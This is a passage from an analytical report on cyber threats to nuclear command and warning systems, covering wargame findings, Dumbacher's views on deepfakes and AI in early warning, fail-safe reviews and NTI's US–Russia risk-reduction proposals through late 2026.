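No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis, and only teams with an exploit used them in the second. Teams that had only the vulnerability tended to become more careful, and some of their players explained that they doubted their own weapons would work. Schneider and colleagues found no team whose written plan gave fear of a cyber vulnerability as a reason for using nuclear weapons.

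The exploit made players bolder. In the second crisis, 82 percent of the teams with only an exploit used it, as did 92 percent of those that also had a vulnerability. A little over 30 percent of the teams without an exploit still planned a cyberattack on the enemy's NC3. Forty-three teams planned attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces, and all but four of those plans included a cyberattack. Nineteen combined the cyberattack with other means, such as air strikes. The instructions described the exploit and the vulnerability in nearly identical terms, yet players trusted the exploit more than they feared the vulnerability.

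Some teams tried to compensate for NC3's vulnerability to cyberattack by giving lower-level commanders authority to launch, or by automating the launch. One told its commanders to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful cyberattack on NC3. Another threatened the enemy with "dead hand orders". NTI found no American plan for such a system, but fear of hackers could eventually become a reason to build one.

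These results are evidence against the idea that a known vulnerability quickly drives leaders to strike first, but they have limits. Only 9 percent of teams, about ten at most, used nuclear weapons in the second crisis, so the gap between 21 and 11 percent depends on very few decisions. The teams had no live opponent to react to their moves. The researchers also deliberately made the cyberattack far more powerful than they considered likely in practice, which makes the vulnerable teams' caution more impressive but may exaggerate how tempting a real exploit would be.

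Above all, the game tested how players responded to a known vulnerability that threatened their ability to launch, not to a false warning. Restraint is easier when a weapon may not work than when an attack may arrive in minutes, as in NTI's first scenario.

The political scientist Jon Lindsay offers an explanation of why the attacker's confidence matters. In the Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, he argues that operations against NC3 can give states a reason to misrepresent the balance of power in a crisis. A state has to keep its exploit secret, because revealing it would help the enemy fix the vulnerability. The two sides then disagree about who is stronger, and the enemy may refuse to back down because it does not know what it has lost. Lindsay and Erik Gartzke add that the access may not last, which puts pressure on the attacker to use it while it can. Schneider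 and colleagues saw this pattern in the teams that paired cyberattacks with air strikes. On this account, cyber operations are most destabilizing when one side has a secret, short-lived advantage. Lindsay also warns of confused decisions and organizational breakdown, which can occur even if neither side calculates well.

Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, uses network theory to argue that modern warning systems can withstand attacks on individual sensors but are vulnerable at their processing centers. Because many sensors overlap, a hacker who disables one or feeds it false signals achieves little, since software can compare it with the rest and discard the bad data. But the sensors send their data to a small number of processing centers, and an enemy who could blind those centers might be tempted to strike first. If the centers also served conventional forces,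 they would be attractive targets in a conventional war. FORGE, as its planners described it in 2020, would have at least some of these features, with many sources of data feeding one ground system.

Separating nuclear from conventional networks does not by itself solve this problem. In Schneider's analysis, a separate nuclear network with a few large centers creates the strongest temptation for a deliberate first strike, because the attacker knows exactly what it is hitting. The most resilient design is a separate network with many small, well-connected parts, but it is also the most expensive and least efficient.

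Schneider considers false data a greater danger than the destruction of equipment. Processing centers are hard to disable, but even a small manipulation of data could lead operators to distrust everything on their screens. If their forces were on high alert and they had authority to launch, confusion could lead to nuclear use. This supports NTI's emphasis on spoofing and lost confidence, but the argument is theoretical. Schneider also notes that people have so far reacted to nuclear false alarms with great caution.

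### Deepfakes and Dumbacher's later views

In her December 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay, Dumbacher turns from false data inside the warning system to false information outside it. Officials who receive a warning also look at foreign leaders' statements, news reports and social media to work out what is happening. A deepfake (a convincing fake video, image or recording) could mislead them. She cites a 2022 deepfake video in which Ukraine's president appeared to tell Ukrainians to lay down their arms, and notes that President Trump sometimes reposts deepfakes.

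Neither example involved a nuclear decision, and a fake video alone would not put missiles on a radar screen. In her more plausible case, an American leader who has just watched a deepfake might mistake a real Russian missile test for the start of an attack. In the invented example above, an alarm from one sensor was real only 1 percent of the time because attacks were so rare. If a deepfake persuaded officials that 1 signal in 100 was an attack, instead of 1 in 100,000, they would judge the same alarm to be about 91 percent likely to be real, even though the sensor was no more accurate than before.

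Some of the people Shaw and colleagues interviewed had similar worries, fearing that an enemy could target the president's sources of information and produce "good decisions based on bad information". The two publications differ more on AI in early warning. NTI's report presents it as an opportunity if developers take precautions, though it records a range of opinions rather than a consensus. Dumbacher writes that early warning and command and control should be "off-limits" for AI because the risks outweigh the benefits.

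In 2025 Dumbacher argued that AI must not replace the people who report incoming missiles. She cited Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who correctly judged a 1983 warning to be false, and research showing that people with average knowledge of AI tend to defer to its answers. Her position was firmer than the one she took at NTI. In 2020 she and Stoutland wanted strict tests before machine learning entered nuclear systems, and an alternative if it failed them. In 2021 she asked at what point a human should verify a computer's interpretation of radar data.

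Dumbacher's argument is stronger against removing people than against using machine learning as an additional check. A program that worked independently of the existing sensors and analysts could reduce false alarms, as the second sensor did in the example. Dumbacher leaves some room for this by accepting partial automation, but she does not say how much is too much. She also treats "hallucinations", the invented facts that language models produce, as a central danger in early warning. Software that sorts infrared signals can make mistakes too, but it need not be a language model or fail in the same way.

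She has also become more willing to question the policies around the technology. She suggests that Congress or the administration might require the president to consult congressional leaders before a nuclear first strike, or set aside time for intelligence officers to verify the information behind the decision. She thinks accuracy should come before speed because the United States could still retaliate after absorbing an attack. The case for FORGE in 2020 had relied heavily on speed.

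By contrast, she has become more accepting of AI in cyber defense. The 2020 report listed cyber defense, along with early warning, as an area where machine learning could add risk. In 2025 Dumbacher includes cybersecurity among the acceptable uses of AI in NC3, together with business processes and backup power. She does not explain why her assessment changed.

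## Security thresholds, fail-safe reviews and talks with Russia

In 2018, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) study group advised every country with nuclear weapons to reduce the cyber risk on its own as far as it could, and advised the United States to pursue diplomacy as well, beginning with Russia. The group considered technical security essential but not enough by itself to give confidence in the weapons, according to the foreword of NTI's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023). Dumbacher and Stoutland's 2020 recommendations mostly concern what the US government could do about its own weapons.

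### Thresholds for new systems

Dumbacher and Stoutland want officials to treat digital security and reliability as seriously as cost, schedule and performance. The administration and Congress would agree on minimum standards, and a digital system would have to meet them before it joined the nuclear forces. The standards would cover at least five kinds of risk:

- intrusion, in which someone exploits a vulnerability to get into the system;
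- loss of access in peacetime or in a crisis, for example because an enemy jams a signal or floods a network with traffic;
- false or corrupted information, including spoofing;
- automated or machine learning software whose logic nobody can explain;
- engineering and management problems that arise when new tools have to work with the rest of the nuclear system.

Security tends to be addressed late in weapons programs, so Dumbacher and Stoutland propose that the Pentagon check these standards at every development milestone. Independent testers would check them again before a system entered service, and testing would continue afterwards.

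Second, they recommend an extra layer of tests designed for digital nuclear systems. Ordinary tests check whether a system meets its written requirements. Dumbacher and Stoutland cite JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, which wants tests of AI to also "probe outside the boundary of expected behavior." For early warning, this could mean giving the software sensor data unlike any it was trained on.

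They do not say how high the thresholds should be, which is difficult to decide for security. Engineers can measure a part's reliability by counting how often it fails. But an attacker looks for a flaw that the testers missed, so a test that finds nothing may only mean that the testers were not good enough. A workable security threshold might have to specify testing conditions, such as how skilled the testers are, how long they have and whether they can see the software's code.

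Another objection is that the Pentagon may not be able to delay a replacement that fails its tests, because some of the current weapons have already outlived their planned service lives. Dumbacher and Stoutland accept this. Where delay is unrealistic, they want the government to spend enough to make the new system trustworthy on time. In other cases, they would relax the schedule or the performance requirements. If a system still falls short, they want officials to seriously consider "an alternative approach", but they do not describe one.

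Money will not always solve the problem, since most of the programs GAO asked in 2026 were already struggling with staff cuts or hiring. Giving up some performance looks more promising. Lin suggests, for example, dropping the ability to send new targets to bombers in flight. If the Air Force dropped a function like this that nuclear operations do not strictly need, it would have less code to secure.

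The third recommendation, to rethink nuclear policy for a digital arsenal that could last into the 2080s, is mostly a list of questions. Dumbacher and Stoutland ask, for example, how officials should present extra information to leaders in a crisis, and whether the United States should change what it says publicly about when it would use nuclear weapons. The experts they interviewed disagreed about land-based missiles. Some wanted to take them off high alert or scrap them, while others thought they might be less exposed to cyberattack than bombers and submarines, and so worth keeping as a hedge. Each side has a point, because these missiles create much of the pressure to act on a false warning but may also be the likeliest to work if hackers disrupt the rest of the arsenal. Dumbacher and Stoutland do not take a side. In *The Cyber-Nuclear Threat*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative does call for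 policies that give the chain of command more time to evaluate a crisis before considering nuclear use.

### The Kirkpatrick committee

Thresholds apply to one new system at a time, so they could miss faults in older equipment, in procedures or in the links between systems. A fail-safe review covers all of these. It is a state's comprehensive review of its own nuclear systems to find and fix ways someone could use them by accident, by mistake or without authority.

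The term "fail-safe" comes from engineering. According to *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025), a European Leadership Network brief, the US Air Force applied it in 1958 to a plan for launching bombers on alert. The bombers could take off on a warning but would not continue to their targets without a specific order, so if communications failed, there would be no attack.

The first full review ran from 1990 to 1992. Senator Sam Nunn urged Defense Secretary Dick Cheney to set up an independent committee, and Cheney chose Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, to lead it. According to *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024), the committee examined whether the command system could meet both parts of the always/never requirement, and produced more than 50 steps to prevent unauthorized, accidental or mistaken use.

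Its best-documented result is coded electronic locks on submarine-launched missiles. The Navy finished installing them in 1996 or 1997, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026). Large parts of the committee's report are still classified, so NTI pieced this together from later Pentagon documents and secondary sources. At least one public statement indicates that the Pentagon also clarified its procedures for sending launch orders. Little is known about what happened to the other steps.

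The committee also studied devices that could destroy a missile after launch. They could stop a missile launched by mistake, but an enemy who obtained the code could use them to defeat a genuine retaliation. Cyberattacks make that trade-off harder, and Dumbacher and Stoutland list self-destruct mechanisms among the options that digital systems might affect. Very little public information exists about what the committee recommended on these devices or whether the Pentagon acted on it.

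### The review of 2022 to 2024

In a March 2020 speech, Nunn, by then co-chair of NTI, proposed that every nuclear-armed state conduct a fail-safe review. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe* traces the campaign that followed to the Kirkpatrick report and to NTI's reports of 2018 and 2020. Dumbacher's work may have helped the campaign but cannot have started it, because the 2020 report came out eight months after Nunn's speech and its three recommendations do not mention a fail-safe review.

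The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) worked with Congress on a law to require a fail-safe review. Section 1644 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2022, passed in December 2021, required the secretary of defense to arrange an independent review, modeled on Kirkpatrick's, of the safety, security and reliability of US nuclear weapons and their supporting systems. The Biden administration committed to the review in October 2022. In *Failsafe Review*, a fact sheet published afterward, NTI asked for a mandate that covered policy as well as technology and included steps the United States could take with other nuclear-armed countries.

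Dumbacher argued publicly for the review in 2022 in *Nuclear Weapons Must Be Safe from Cyber Threats*, an article in the foreign policy magazine *The National Interest*. Her co-author, Lynn Rusten, ran the Nuclear Threat Initiative's nuclear policy program and had held senior posts at the State Department and on the National Security Council staff. They described digital security risks as "more significant than ever before" and wanted security and reliability to have priority in any system that supports nuclear deterrence. According to NTI's *NTI Experts Warn of Inherent Cyber Risks Associated with Nuclear Weapons*, they thought the review could find gaps that a cyberattack might exploit and identify ways to work with other nuclear states to reduce the risk. Russia had by then invaded Ukraine, but they argued that the United States and Russia still had a "mutual existential interest" in avoiding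 nuclear use.

The review ended in 2024, and its findings are secret. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) says Congress has been briefed on it but gives no date, while Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that Congress had not been. NTI is more likely to know, since it helped bring about the law and Berghofer was only assuming.

Berghofer also noted that the Trump administration, which took office shortly after the review ended, had said nothing publicly about it or about carrying out its findings. There is therefore no public evidence that the review has changed anything. Changes could have been made without being announced, since the Pentagon's plans for the coded locks did not appear in a public policy document until 1994, two years after the Kirkpatrick report.

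### Persuading other countries

Since 2023 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) has tried to interest other nuclear-armed states in fail-safe reviews. It has worked with partner networks in Europe and Asia to organize workshops with experts and officials from China, France, the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan. In February 2026, 75 former officials, military leaders and experts from 21 countries called for stronger safeguards, according to NTI's Steve Andreasen. They asked the five nuclear powers recognized by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) to support fail-safe measures in a joint statement. As of Berghofer's brief, the United States was the only country known to have carried out comprehensive fail-safe reviews.

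NTI's main argument for fail-safe reviews is that a state can review its own weapons without negotiation, a treaty or verification. Other countries benefit too, since they could be the victims of an accidental launch, but a secret review does little to reassure them. Moscow cannot tell whether the American reviewers found a serious flaw, or whether the Pentagon then fixed it. Publishing the details would show attackers where the weaknesses are. According to the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe in the Asia-Pacific*, Syed Ali Zia Jaffery argued in July 2026 that the reviews could increase transparency. That depends on governments disclosing something about them.

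Berghofer suggests that governments disclose who is responsible for the safeguards and how they review them, without revealing technical secrets. France already does some of this. Its defense code sets out the controls on its nuclear weapons, including separating the people who secure the weapons from those who carry out orders, and the government reports to parliament on these controls. Britain has no comparable single document. Such disclosure shows that someone is responsible for the safeguards, but not that a particular warning system could withstand spoofing.

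French officials tend to avoid the term "fail-safe" because they regard their controls as specific to France, and the term does not translate easily into Chinese or Russian. Berghofer proposes that the five powers start with a glossary.

### Six proposals for Washington and Moscow

The study group's advice on diplomacy led to an unofficial dialogue among American, British and Russian experts. NTI took American experts to Moscow in 2019 for the first talks, and the group met online in 2020 and 2021. The Russians included a retired general who had been chief of staff of the strategic missile forces. NTI published six proposals in September 2023, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made official cooperation much less likely.

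Dumbacher took part in the dialogue, and Stoutland thanks her in the acknowledgments along with other NTI staff. The report names no author, and participants did not have to agree with all of it, so it is unclear which proposals she supported. But one proposal, that both countries improve the cybersecurity of their nuclear systems, repeats the first recommendation of 2020 almost word for word. The report also calls for a fail-safe review in each country.

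Another proposal is to reduce entanglement by separating nuclear systems from conventional and civilian ones where possible. The Nuclear Threat Initiative accepts that complete separation would be expensive.

The experts also proposed that only the officials who can order nuclear use, in the United States the president, should approve a cyber operation that might disrupt another country's nuclear forces. Either country could adopt this rule alone, and it would prevent an intelligence agency from taking such a risk without the president's knowledge. The rule works only if the agency recognizes that its target has a nuclear role, which is hard when so many systems serve both nuclear and conventional missions.

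The most ambitious proposal is non-interference, under which each country would stay out of the other's nuclear weapons, NC3 and warning systems. The ban would cover spying as well as sabotage, because a government that discovers an intruder may not be able to tell one from the other. It would also cover suppliers and the nuclear systems of any other country that complies with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

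NTI acknowledges that reliable verification "may be very difficult, or even impossible". Satellites can photograph missile silos, but a secret way into a computer network leaves nothing for an inspector to count, so a state could sign the pledge and keep its exploits. The temptation to cheat could be strong, since most teams that had an exploit in Schneider and colleagues' wargame used it.

Intelligence agencies would also have to give up a source of information. NTI argues that losing it would not seriously affect either side's strategic calculations, because the information would probably not be decisive. It offers no evidence for this, and the agencies might well disagree. Access to an enemy's command network could reveal preparations for an attack, or show in a crisis that there were none.

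The two governments would first have to agree on which systems the pledge protects. A precise list would help hackers avoid nuclear systems, but it would also help others find them. A third country or a criminal group could still break in, and the victim might then accuse the other signatory of breaking the pledge.

The pledge could be useful even without verification. It would give each government a reason to restrain its own agencies, and make it more embarrassing if the other side caught them breaking it. NTI suggests that a country could begin with a voluntary commitment of its own. But such a promise would not be a substitute for securing the systems.

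NTI also proposes that both countries stop threatening a nuclear response to a cyberattack. It allows for "a potentially important exception," in which a state might keep the option of nuclear retaliation against a cyberattack that severely affects its nuclear command or warning systems.

The proposal would still rule out a nuclear response to an attack on, say, a power grid, but its exception covers attacks on NC3, which matter most here. Supporters could argue that the threat deters such attacks. However, the same report describes deterrence policies as ineffective against cyber threats and warns that leaders might blame the wrong country. A government whose warning and communications systems had just failed would struggle to identify the attacker. One team in the wargame nevertheless adopted such a policy.

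The remaining proposal is for more transparency and better communication between the United States and Russia. The experts wanted the two governments to contact each other within hours of a suspicious cyber incident involving nuclear systems, and to give notice of cyber exercises. Contact within hours is fast enough when someone finds malware in a network, but not when there is a missile warning and leaders have only minutes. NTI also notes that the existing links between the two countries' risk-reduction centers might not survive a nuclear crisis, so leaders would need new secure channels.

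Officers who receive a missile warning could also check it against a shared list of expected missile and space launches. In 2000 the American and Russian presidents agreed to open a center in Moscow where personnel from both countries would exchange warning data around the clock. It never opened, because the governments could not settle disputes over taxes and liability, and Russia grew more concerned about American missile defense. A second attempt in 2009 also failed. NTI now suggests an online center, which would avoid some of these problems and could include China.

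A list of this kind would help most when officers might mistake a real but harmless launch for an attack, as in Dumbacher's example of the misread Russian missile test. It would help much less against a spoofed warning, because neither the false missiles nor a real surprise attack would be on the list. Data from the other side's radars and satellites could show that no missile was in the air, but in a crisis officers might suspect the other side of lying.

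### Official talks in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. That left the two countries without a bilateral nuclear arms control agreement for the first time in decades, according to the Arms Control Association's *Joint Statement from High-Ranking Former Officials and Nuclear Experts Across the Globe* (2026).

Diplomacy revived somewhat in November. Russia, China and the United States were discussing a mutual commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026). RIA Novosti's *Контроль над вооружениями должен обсуждаться Россией и США, заявил Песков* (2026) reported that the Kremlin's spokesman said arms control was a matter for Russia and the United States first.

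Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) reports that the three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November and declared that their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The passage it quotes does not mention cyberattacks. A day later, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said he saw no grounds to expect formal talks on nuclear arms control, either with Washington alone or among all three countries, but that the leaders' meetings might bring a detailed discussion closer.
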